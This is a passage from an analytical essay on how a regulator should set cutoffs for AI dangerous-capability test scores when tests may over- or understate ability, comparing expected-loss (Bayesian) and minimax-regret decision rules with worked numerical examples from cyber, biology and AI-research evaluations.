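where each p is the chance that one route works. Anterola and colleagues use this formula for the start of a cyberattack, when the attacker might get in either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. The Last Ones doesn't measure this advantage, because every attempt starts from the same point inside the network.

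In Gekker and colleagues' illustrative example, a model reaches the threshold when its code moves through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Suppose there are four ways to do this, and the model has an independent 5% chance of success with each. A tester who builds a mock network that allows only one of them measures 5%, half the threshold. An attacker who can try all four has a success rate of 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, nearly twice the threshold.

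The calculation assumes that the four routes succeed or fail independently. If all four depend on a skill the model usually lacks, they may fail together, and the chance that at least one works stays close to 5%. That chance can't exceed 20%, and it reaches 20% only if no two routes ever work on the same occasion. Testing each route separately would therefore only narrow the answer to between 5% and 20%. To find out more, the tester would have to let the model choose among the routes.

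Tests can also understate what a model can do when they check only for attack routes the testers thought of. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, using attack paths that the testers hadn't put there. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, with its safeguards switched off. If these models had failed on one planted route, that would have been poor evidence that they couldn't break in.

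### The dispute over company tests in 2025

In 2025, critics argued that AI companies were making several of these mistakes in their safety reports. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. But METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models.

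Scores also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic still counted a single attempt on such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The critics also pointed to a cyber test by Meta on which other researchers raised a score from 5% to 100%. They agreed with Meta that the model wasn't dangerous, but the test couldn't support that conclusion.

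The companies said their results, taken together, showed that the models were below the relevant danger limits. Anthropic also said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, which may explain part of the gap. But it didn't say why, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap came from weak elicitation. The critics also complained that companies rarely said what score would have changed their minds, which makes it hard to know whether better elicitation would have changed a decision.

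Some of this has improved. AISI now tests the most advanced models at several budgets and checks whether their performance is still improving when the tokens run out. It has also tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. In March 2026 it noted that some organizations had begun to publish their limits on tokens, time and cost, though not consistently. But a small budget matters more now than in early 2025, when agents could make little use of a large one. A company that fixed every problem on the critics' list but kept its old token limit could still understate its models' abilities by more than before.

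### Whether the errors cancel out

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack because nobody is defending the network and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. It is also harder, because a real attacker could choose another way in, spend more or use better software. We can't assume that these differences roughly cancel out, because AISI has measured how much a larger token budget improves results but not how many steps an active defender would prevent. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

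Whether a test score is too high or too low also depends on who uses the model. The same score can overstate what a novice attacker could do with it and understate what a government with its own hackers could do.

In biology, the overstatement is probably larger for novices, at least for the mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial. More tokens can improve a novice's plan, but the novice still has to grow the cells. A trained biologist with a laboratory has less difficulty with the physical work, so weak elicitation could matter more.

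Cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, and an agent can try something, see that it failed and try again. Scores from small budgets are therefore probably too low when the target is weakly defended. It is unclear whether they are too low or too high when the target is well defended, though the Zero Energy results make it harder to argue that stronger security alone would stop the newest models.

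In AI research, the most important user is often the company that built the model. It has enough computing power to run the model many times and expert staff to pick the best result, which suggests that single-attempt scores are too low. But the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected much of the AI-written code that passed automated tests. Overall, scores are probably too low for work that a program can check thoroughly, and could be too high for work that needs human judgment. Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by basing their threshold for AI research on whether AI progress speeds up.

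The balance can also shift after release, as users find better methods and tokens get cheaper. Defenders can use the same time to fix weaknesses, so the danger doesn't necessarily grow. But suppose the regulator's test overstates the ability of the model that scored 46 by 8 points and understates it by 3, so its true ability is 41. If better tools raise the understatement to 13 points within a year and nothing else changes, the score on file will still be 46, but the model's true ability will be 51, which is above the danger limit.

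## Setting the cutoff when the bias can be given probabilities

The regulator in the running example doesn't know whether the test overstates or understates ability, so it can't simply correct the score of 46. But it may be able to say how likely each size of bias is. It can then calculate the expected loss of each option, which is the average loss over all possible abilities, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Statisticians call this the Bayes criterion. As *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019) explains, the regulator can apply it in two steps, first using the test result to update its beliefs about the model and then choosing.

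### The expected-loss rule

The rule is simplest when each error has a fixed cost, K for a missed danger and 1 for a false alarm. If the model is above the danger limit with probability p, the expected loss is Kp without safeguards and 1 − p with them. Safeguards are therefore the better choice when

Kp ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + K)

At K = 1, the regulator should act when the probability of danger is at least 50%. This threshold falls to 9% at K = 10 and to 1% at K = 100.

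Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace this rule to a 1975 paper on medical treatment by Pauker and Kassirer. We can also work backwards from a threshold to the K it implies. For example, one American guideline suggests considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. If that figure came from the formula, a missed cancer would count as about 59 times worse than an unnecessary prescription. K can also be below 1. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to the choice of whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order. In its main results, a miss counts as half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a probability of two-thirds.

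In the running example the costs aren't fixed, because they grow with the distance from the limit. The regulator then needs two averages. The expected excess is the average number of points by which the model is above the limit, counting zero whenever it is below. The expected shortfall is the same average for points below the limit. The regulator should require safeguards when

K × expected excess ≥ expected shortfall

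### Why bias of unknown sign doesn't cancel out

Suppose that before the test, the regulator treats every level of the model's ability as equally likely (a flat prior). If the test has no bias, true ability given a score of 46 follows a bell curve centered on 46 with a standard deviation of 3, the same as the test's noise.

Now suppose the test may be biased, and the regulator thinks the bias follows a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6. That puts about 90% of the probability between −10 and +10. The best guess of the model's ability is still 46, but the standard deviation of that estimate rises to √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7.

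For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, let d = (50 − m)/s be the distance to the limit in standard deviations. Then

expected excess = s × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))]

where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d and Φ(d) is the area to the left of d. The expected shortfall is the expected excess plus 50 − m, which is 4 points here.

| | Noise only | Noise and bias |
|---|---|---|
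| Probability of danger | 9% | 28% |
| Expected excess | 0.13 | 1.14 |
| Expected shortfall | 4.13 | 5.14 |
| K at which the decision flips | about 32 | about 4.5 |

At K = 10, a regulator who trusts the test should leave the model alone, since the expected loss is 1.3 without safeguards and 4.1 with them. A regulator who allows for bias should require safeguards, because the figures are now 11.4 and 5.1. The score is the same and so is the best guess of ability. (With fixed costs, the flipping point falls from a K of about 10 to about 2.6.)

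Bias can matter even when it is as likely to be positive as negative. In the table, allowing for bias adds about one point to both the expected excess and the expected shortfall. These additions are equally bad only if K is 1. At K = 10, the extra point of excess is ten times as bad as the extra point of shortfall.

The same calculation gives the cutoff for any K:

| Loss ratio K | Cutoff with noise only | Cutoff with noise and bias |
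|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 47.3 | 44.0 |
| 100 | 44.8 | 38.5 |

Doubt about the test lowers the cutoff when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and raises it when a false alarm is worse. A false alarm might be worse if the feared misuse is minor and the safeguards would keep security staff from a tool they need. At K = 1/10, a model that scores 54 needs safeguards if the test has no bias but not if it may be biased.

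### When the regulator knows more

The cutoff shifts by the average bias if the regulator suspects that the bias leans one way. If the regulator expects the test to overstate ability by 4 points, give or take the same 6, its cutoff at K = 10 rises from 44 to 48. If it expects an understatement of 4 points, the cutoff falls to 40. Evidence about the direction of the bias can therefore matter as much as evidence about its size.

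Knowledge about the model's ability, for example from its predecessors, can matter even more. Suppose the regulator expected an ability of about 40 before the test, with a standard deviation of 5. After a score of 46, its best guess is about 42, and it should require safeguards only if K is above about 210. If it had expected 52, its best guess would be just under 50, and it should require safeguards if K is above about 1.1. So two regulators with the same score and the same view of the test could reach opposite decisions.

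Doubt about a test makes the decision stricter when the regulator has little other evidence. When the regulator has good reason to think the model harmless, doubt can make the decision more lenient, because it is also a reason to discount an alarming score. Suppose the regulator again expected 40, K is 10, and the model scores 56. If the test has no bias, the best guess is about 52 and the regulator should require safeguards. If the test may be biased as before, the score carries less weight, the best guess drops to about 46, and the regulator should not require them. A company that wants to avoid safeguards could exploit this effect, so the regulator should write down its prior before it sees the result.

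### What it is worth to learn the sign

Suppose the regulator knows that the test is off by exactly 8 points but not in which direction, and ignore noise. The model's true ability is either 38 or 54, with equal probability. Losses are measured in units of the loss from a one-point false alarm. Without safeguards, the regulator loses 4K if the true ability is 54, or 2K on average. With safeguards, it loses 12 if the true ability is 38, or 6 on average. A regulator who knew the direction would always choose correctly and lose nothing. Knowing the direction therefore reduces the average loss by the smaller of 2K and 6, which is 2 units at K = 1 and 6 units at K = 10.

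The value of a study stops rising at K = 3. Above that point, the regulator would require safeguards without a study, so a study can only help by sparing a harmless model from them. At K = 1, the regulator would not otherwise require safeguards, so a study is useful because it might show that the model is dangerous.

Real studies can be wrong. A study that points in the right direction 80% of the time is worth only 0.8 units at K = 10 and 0.4 at K = 1. At K = 10, a study that is right less than 77% of the time is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk for the regulator to drop the safeguards. At K = 100, a study must be right at least 97% of the time to be worth anything.

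*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, and sets K at 100. If a dangerous model would answer 1 in 100 prompts harmfully and an acceptable model half as many, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers to approve the model. If the dangerous model's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable model's is still half that, the regulator needs about 92,000. As with any test, more prompts reduce noise but not bias.

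A study of the bias, such as an uplift trial, also takes time. Hong and colleagues began their laboratory trial in late June 2025 and published it in February 2026, almost eight months later. Suppose the regulator's decision covers one year, losses build up evenly, and the result arrives after eight months. Even a perfect study can then save only a third of the loss, or 2 units instead of 6 at K = 10. If a unit were worth $1 million, the $1.9 million trial would barely pay for itself. The trial would be worth much more if its result also applied to the next few models, but the bias can change between models.

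In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) calculate the highest price at which a further study is worthwhile, without needing a prior. They applied their method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median price was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, so a few programs accounted for most of the value. The method leaves out what people lose while they wait, which they consider reasonable when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. The delay is usually not that short for AI models that companies replace every few months.

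A calibration study is therefore most useful when the decision is close, a plausible result would reverse it, and the result will arrive in time to affect it. A regulator can check the second condition in advance by asking what it would do after each possible result. If it would require safeguards in every case, it doesn't need the study for this decision.

The study may itself be biased. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a post about the laboratory trial, notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. The calculation has to include that uncertainty, which makes the study less useful.

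### Where the probabilities come from

The standard deviation of 6 was invented. A real regulator would have few trials to draw on, so it would mostly have to ask experts for its figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, sees and discusses the others' answers, and then revises their own, but the experts don't have to agree. A computer then draws repeatedly from all the experts' ranges to produce a distribution.

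Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this for the bias itself in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, in effect asking experts what a test score implies about real-world risk. They used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. They told the experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance if it had help from a model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty.

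The experts worked in two groups. For a model whose hardest puzzle took the fastest team 42 minutes, the four people in one group settled on chances between 35% and 45%, and the three in the other on 27% or 28%. The first group thought that many criminals have little technical skill and would gain a lot. The second thought that isolated puzzles have little to do with the messy work of making malware. The numbers themselves are unreliable, because there were only seven experts and two of them turned out to have misread the question. But the groups disagreed about the test, not the model, and Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. They recommend uplift studies instead.

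Experts can also err in the same direction, as they did when they overestimated the results of the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 77 people and compared them by background. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% success for novices with AI. The actual figure was 5.2%. People with a record of accurate forecasting but no special knowledge of biology came closest, with a median forecast of 16%.

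An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, found an error in the other direction. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. So experts underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much the models would help in a laboratory. Both errors would lead them to underestimate how much the scores overstate ability.

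Bayesians usually reply that a regulator can't avoid these judgments by declining to make them. Suppose the regulator has a flat prior, sets K at 10, sees a score of 46 and does nothing. If it expects the bias to average zero, doing nothing makes sense only if the standard deviation of the bias is below about 3.3. The regulator has then made an assumption about the bias without stating it, so nobody can check it.

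The regulator also doesn't need an exact figure. Any standard deviation above 3.3 leads to the same decision, so it doesn't matter whether experts say 5 or 9. Dominitz and Manski make the same point about medicine, where a doctor needs to know only which side of the threshold a patient is on. This reply works well when the experts' estimates are far from 3.3. Near 3.3, assuming a bell curve or a mean of zero can change the decision, and Dominitz and Manski warn that a threshold that is right for a correct model may be wrong for a mistaken one. Economists who study policy choice often do without such distributions. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) notes that most of the recent theory focuses on the worst case instead.

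New evidence can improve the probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks of linked probabilities that analysts update as tests and incident reports come in. People seem to update on new evidence, though modestly. After the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey saw the trial's results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together.

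### When the experts disagree

Suppose one expert thinks the test overstates ability by 4 points on average and another thinks it understates ability by 4, both with a standard deviation of 6. If the regulator averages their best guesses, it gets a mean bias of zero and the decision flips at a K of 4.5, as before, but this ignores their disagreement. If the regulator instead gives each expert's whole distribution half the weight, the decision flips at a K of about 3.6. Disagreement between experts adds to the uncertainty about the bias, so it lowers the flipping point, as other sources of uncertainty do.

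Experts may disagree even more about how bad the harm would be. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a related study of cyberattacks, found that experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. If half the experts think the harm implies a K of 2 and half a K of 40, and their views of K are unrelated to their views of the bias, the expected loss depends on their views of K only through the average, 21. The regulator should then require safeguards, although half of its experts would not. Averaging is reasonable when the experts disagree about facts, but when they disagree about how to weigh a death against a delay, there is no particular reason to prefer the average, and someone with the authority to decide has to choose K.

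### Catastrophic losses

The rule is weakest when a very unlikely outcome is bad enough to dominate the sum. At K = 1, the regulator who allows for bias would not require safeguards, and is better off by 4 units on average. If there is also a small chance of a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm and that safeguards would prevent, the decision flips once that chance is above 0.04%. Regulators can't use the test to distinguish a chance of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, and experts may not be able to distinguish them either. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Those estimates cover all human-caused outbreaks, accidental or deliberate, not just those that one model helps to cause, but there is no reason to expect more agreement about one model.

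Some people conclude that expected loss is the wrong tool for such risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradition that treats certain risks as intolerable whatever the benefits, as the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons do. A Bayesian would answer that even a ban needs a rule for deciding when it applies. With the bell curves used here, a model that scores only 20 still has about a 4 in a million chance of being above the limit. A regulator that is unwilling to restrict that model has accepted some probability of disaster, and would do better to state what that probability is.

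A Bayesian would also say that a catastrophe ought to dominate the sum if it is that bad. But the sum should include only the expected loss that safeguards would prevent. If safeguards would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth, the 10,000 units become 1,000, and the flipping point rises from 0.04% to 0.4%. Safeguards may also cause rare but very large harms, such as delaying work on a vaccine.

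These replies show how to set up the calculation but don't supply the missing probability. Both 0.04% and 0.4% are well inside the range the forecasters gave, so a regulator could justify either decision by choosing which forecasters to believe.

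## Setting the cutoff when only bounds on the bias are known

A regulator who doesn't trust any set of probabilities for the bias may still be willing to say how large the bias could be. Economists call this partial identification, because even unlimited data would only place the truth within a range. For the model that scored 46 in the running example, that range is 36 to 56.

### An experiment that may not apply

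Economists face this problem when they use an experiment on one group of people to choose a policy for another. Volunteers in a trial of job training, for example, may gain more from the training than other people would. *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments* (Stoye, 2012) studied how to choose a policy using an experiment with this kind of limited validity. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extended the result to several measurements at once and applied it to a school-building program in Burkina Faso. Under a plausible range of assumptions, the rule was not to build schools in the next 20% of villages.

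*Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) gives the simplest version of the model. A decision-maker wants to adopt a policy if its effect on the target population is positive, but sees only a noisy estimate of its effect in an experiment. The two effects differ by at most k, in either direction, and the decision-maker knows k. The noise follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ.

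None of these papers is about AI, so applying them to capability tests is new, but it takes little adaptation. The safeguards take the place of the policy, and the model's true ability minus the danger limit takes the place of the policy's effect. The estimate is the score minus the limit, which is −4 for a model that scores 46, and k is the largest possible bias. The mathematics still holds if losses grow linearly, as they do in the running example. The assumption that a regulator knows k for a real test is much harder to defend.

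### Two criteria that give little help

A decision rule specifies what to do at every possible score. A rule should at least be admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in at least one case. This requirement is useful when a test has no bias, because only rules with a single cutoff meet it.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that every rule is admissible if the test may be biased. Even a rule that required safeguards only for models scoring *below* 50 would be admissible. Models with an average score of 46, for example, could be dangerous or harmless. Restricting them more often helps if they are dangerous and hurts if they are harmless, so a rival rule could beat this one only if it restricted them exactly as often. The same holds for every other average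 score that leaves the truth in doubt. When the noise follows a bell curve, two rules that restrict models equally often at all of these average scores are the same rule, so no different rule can beat the first.

Another criterion, maximin, picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Economists usually measure results against the status quo, which counts as zero. Suppose K is 1 and the status quo is a model without safeguards. After a score of 46, adding safeguards could make things up to 14 points worse or up to 6 points better. Because the worst case is below zero, the maximin choice is to leave the model without safeguards. Now suppose the status quo is a model with safeguards. Removing them could make things up to 6 points worse or up to 14 points better, so the maximin choice is to keep them.

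The facts are the same in both cases, and the decision depends only on which option the regulator calls the status quo. For a new model that nobody has used yet, either label would be reasonable. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the score, because any rule that sometimes departs from it will occasionally do so by mistake. Even a score of 90 could in principle come from a harmless model with extraordinary noise.

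### Minimax regret

Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision given the truth. If a rule relies on noisy data, its expected regret is the chance of a wrong decision times the loss it causes. Manski considers a new treatment that would either add four years to patients' lives or take away two-thirds of a year. A conventional test has a 20% chance of missing a good treatment and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. Its expected regret is 0.8 years if the treatment is good and 0.03 years if it is bad. Swapping the two error rates would lower the larger expected regret from 0.8 to 0.2 years.

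Minimax regret picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. For a score of 46 with K at 1 and no noise, only the two ends of the range matter:

| Response | Regret if true ability is 36 | Regret if true ability is 56 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Full safeguards | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 30% of full safeguards | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If the regulator has to choose between full safeguards and none, it should choose none. But it would do better with a partial response, which limits the regret in both cases. The best share is 6/(6 + 14), or 0.30, because it makes the two regrets equal.

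Qiu and Stoye present a theorem that covers the case with noise. Let x be the score minus the limit, and let K be 1.

- If k ≤ σ√(π/2), which is about 1.25σ, the regulator should require safeguards when x is above zero and not otherwise. This is the same rule as for an unbiased test.
- If k is larger, an optimal rule is to do nothing when x is below −k\*, require full safeguards when x is above k\*, and choose a response of (x + k\*)/(2k\*) in between. Here k\* is the positive solution of k\* = k × [1 − 2Φ(−k\*/σ)], where Φ is the same bell-curve area as before.

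With σ = 3, the regulator can ignore any bias of up to 3.76 points, so it should not require safeguards for a model that scores 46 if k is 3. If k is 10, k\* is 9.99 and the best response to a score of 46 is again about 0.30. Partial responses are optimal for all scores between about 40 and 60 in this case.

The more precise the test, the less bias the regulator can ignore. If the regulator averages nine runs, σ falls to 1 and the largest bias it can ignore falls to 1.25 points. A possible bias of 3 points, which the regulator could ignore after one run, now calls for a partial response at scores between about 47 and 53.

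### A game against Nature

The proof treats the decision as a game. The regulator chooses a rule, and then an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses the model's true ability and the test's bias to maximize the expected regret.

Suppose the regulator requires safeguards whenever the score is above 50. Nature could choose a model with an average score of exactly 50 and a true ability of 50 + k. The regulator would miss it half the time, for an expected regret of k/2. If Nature chose a slightly weaker model with a lower average score, the regulator would miss it more often, but each miss would do less harm. When the noise is large compared with k, the lower average hardly changes the chance of a miss, so expected regret falls. Once k exceeds σ√(π/2), expected regret rises instead, which is where the constant in the theorem comes from.

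Above that point, dangerous models may usually score below 50, or harmless ones may usually score above it. In either case, a regulator who always followed the score would be wrong more often than right. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the game of matching pennies to explain why randomizing helps. A player who always makes the same choice can lose every round, while one who chooses by coin toss breaks even on average. In the running example with k at 10, the partial response lowers the largest expected regret from about 6 to 5.

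When k is above the threshold, Montiel Olea and colleagues find that infinitely many rules are optimal under minimax regret. Stoye's original rule, for example, gives a response of 0.29 at a score of 46, almost the same as above. But at a score of 39 it gives 0.07, while the rule in the theorem gives zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues favor the rule in the theorem because it calls for partial responses over the narrowest range of scores.

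They also consider a policymaker with studies from several countries, where the possible bias is larger for countries less like the policymaker's own. If even the study from the most similar country could be biased by more than 1.25 times its noise, an optimal rule uses that study alone. An AI regulator in the same position would rely only on its most realistic test, however many others it had.

### Whether restricted access is a partial response

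In the economists' model, a response of 0.30 means that 30% of a population, chosen at random, gets the new policy. The mathematics is the same for a lottery with a 30% chance of giving everyone the policy. For it to apply to an AI model, a response of 0.30 would have to prevent 30% of the harm that full safeguards would prevent, at 30% of their cost.

Applying safeguards to a random 30% of users might achieve this for common kinds of fraud, where each criminal does separate, limited damage. It wouldn't work for a catastrophe that any one of several groups could cause. If ten groups want to build a weapon and each would succeed with unrestricted access, the chance that all ten are restricted is about six in a million. Attackers could also borrow or buy an unrestricted account. Montiel Olea and colleagues assume that treating one person doesn't affect others, which is false here.

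One way to stage a release is to keep the safeguards on for only part of the period the decision covers. If that period is a year and harm builds up evenly, keeping them on for the first 30% of the year prevents 30% of the harm. The reduction is smaller if attackers can wait, but the delay also lets the regulator learn more about the model, a benefit the theory leaves out. A company can't stage a release this way once it has let people download the model.

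A company that limits access to people it trusts may prevent much more harm than one that chooses at random, for the same cost. We can judge such a measure by the same calculation. Suppose restricted access prevents 60% of the harm at 20% of the cost of full safeguards. For the model that scored 46, the regret is 2.4 if true ability is 56 and 2.8 if it is 36. The maximum is therefore 2.8, compared with 4.2 for a random 30%. But a measure that prevents only 10% of the harm at half the cost of full safeguards has a maximum regret of 7, which is worse than doing nothing. Restricted access can therefore count as a partial response, but the regulator needs to estimate how much harm it prevents and what it costs.

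The difference between a share and a lottery matters to anyone who especially dislikes large mistakes. If true ability is 36, a 30% share gives a certain regret of 4.2 points, while a 30% lottery gives a regret of either 14 points or zero. The average regret is the same, but the average *squared* regret is about 18 for the share and 59 for the lottery. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) uses squared regret and finds that the best response is then always partial, even without bias. With an unbiased test and noise of 3, the best response would be about 0.04 at a score of 46. It moves closer to one half as the possible bias grows.

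### When a missed danger is worse than a false alarm

In the theorem, both errors count as equally bad. If the losses are unequal and we ignore noise, we can derive a cutoff directly. This is a calculation for the running example, not a published theorem.

Let o be the most by which the test could overstate ability and u the most by which it could understate it. A model with score s then has a true ability between s − o and s + u. If the danger limit is L and the range includes it, the largest regret is K × (s + u − L) without safeguards and L − s + o with them. A regulator who must choose between all and nothing should require safeguards when the first is at least as large as the second, which means when

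s − L ≥ (o − K × u)/(K + 1)

With o and u both at 10, the cutoff compares with the one from the expected-loss rule as follows:

| Loss ratio K | Minimax regret, bias within 10 points | Expected loss, with probabilities for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
| 100 | 40.2 | 38.5 |

The expected-loss figures include noise and the minimax figures don't, so small differences between them mean little. For a score of 46, both rules require safeguards at K = 10 and neither does at K = 1. At very high K, minimax regret is more lenient because its cutoff never falls below 40. A model that scores less than 40 is harmless even if the test understates its ability by the full 10 points. The expected-loss rule uses a bell curve, which has no such limit, so its cutoff can fall below 40.

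If a partial response is possible, the best share again makes the two regrets equal. At a score of 46, the model could be up to 6 points above the limit or up to 14 below it, so the best share is 6K/(6K + 14), which is 0.30 at K = 1 and 0.81 at K = 10.

The formula also suggests that, if missed dangers are much worse than false alarms, a regulator gains more from checking how many points stronger elicitation could add to the score than from checking how much the test inflates it. At K = 10, one more point of possible understatement lowers the cutoff by 0.91 points, while one more point of possible overstatement raises it by only 0.09.

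Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, solved the case with noise and unequal losses but no bias. He multiplies the regret from adopting a bad new policy by a weight, then finds the cutoff at which the maximum of this weighted regret equals the maximum regret from rejecting a good policy. If missed dangers count ten times as much as false alarms (K = 10), his method gives a cutoff of about 47.4 in the running example. The model that scored 46 would therefore need no safeguards even with this weight, provided the test had no bias.

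The same method gives the weight that a conventional significance test implies. Opocher reports that a one-sided test at the 5% level makes sense only if adopting a bad policy is about 102 times worse than rejecting a good one. At the 1% level, it must be about 970 times worse.

Which error gets the larger weight depends on whether the regulator presumes that a model is harmless or dangerous. If it presumes that the model is harmless and requires safeguards only when the evidence of danger is significant at 5%, it treats a false alarm as 102 times worse than a missed danger, so K is 1/102. With noise of 3 and no bias, it would require safeguards only for scores above 54.9. If it instead presumes danger and the company has to show otherwise, it treats a missed danger as 102 times worse, so K is 102, and it would exempt only models that score below 45.1. Two regulators could both say that they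 use the usual 5% standard and differ by a factor of more than 10,000 in how they weigh the errors.

Few people who use the 5% standard have deliberately chosen how to weigh the two kinds of error. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that medical trials customarily allow a 5% chance of one error and a 10–20% chance of the other, but that this custom gives clinicians no reason to prefer that balance.

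### The choice of bounds

Minimax regret avoids probabilities but needs bounds, which can be just as arbitrary. Qiu and Stoye's application shows how much the bounds matter. They ask whether Colombia should raise the test score that students need for a college subsidy, and estimate that raising it by 38 points would cost about $6,400 per student affected. But the data cover only students near the old threshold, so Qiu and Stoye must assume how quickly the subsidy's effect could change further away. They try three assumptions, which they call "admittedly ad hoc". The possible bias is about $4,100, $8,200 or $12,200, and the recommended response is 0, 0.11 or 0.24.

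The regulator may not need exact figures, though, just as with the expected-loss rule. In the running example, with K at 10 and a possible overstatement of 10 points, the all-or-nothing rule requires safeguards for a score of 46 if the test could understate ability by at least 5.4 points.

Ishihara and Kitagawa (2026), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, suggest using the results of earlier studies to set the bounds. They apply their method to job training, with data from 14 randomized trials. AI regulators have far fewer uplift trials to draw on.

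A Bayesian would add that the bounds themselves act as a prior, since a regulator who sets them at 10 points treats a bias of 11 as impossible. Within the bounds, the rule ignores which values are likely, so a regulator who thinks the bias is almost certainly below 3 points but can't exclude 10 gets the same cutoff as one who thinks 10 is quite likely. Nature's strategy in the game also acts as a prior. With k at 10, it gives equal chances to a true ability of 40 and one of 60, both with an average score of 50. The recommended rule is a best response to that prior, though few regulators would believe it. Methods that check a cutoff against many sets of assumptions can make some use of what the regulator knows.

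### The list of options

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the score is 46, K is 1, and we consider only the two extreme abilities. In a choice between full safeguards and none, the rule picks none, because the largest regret is 6 without safeguards and 14 with them. Now suppose there is a third option, an emergency program that combines safeguards with better public defenses. It loses 17 points if the model is harmless, but leaves society 10 points better off than safeguards alone if the model is dangerous, because the defenses also work against other threats.

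If true ability is 56, the emergency program is now the best choice, so the regret of every other option rises by 10. The largest regret becomes 16 for no safeguards, 14 for full safeguards and 17 for the program. The regulator should now require full safeguards, even though the model, the test and the two original options haven't changed. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the decision. The expected-loss rule doesn't have this problem, because it scores each option separately.

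Adding an option doesn't always change the regret of the others. Epanomeritakis and Viviano add the option of gathering more evidence, and it leaves the other regrets unchanged because they compare each decision with that of someone who knows the truth and acts at once. That person would never run another study. Their rule is to act when the evidence is strong in either direction and to gather more when it is in between. But they assume that the studies are unbiased, so the rule doesn't apply to further runs of a biased test.

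### Before and after seeing the score

Expected regret averages over all the scores a test might produce, so minimax regret evaluates a rule before the result is known. As Opocher stresses, its guarantee applies to the method, not to the particular recommendation. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes an application with 18 subgroups in which the minimax-regret rule withholds a treatment that would be given under a conventional significance test. In one subgroup, the p-value was 0.041, and a reasonable decision-maker who saw that evidence might want to abandon the rule.

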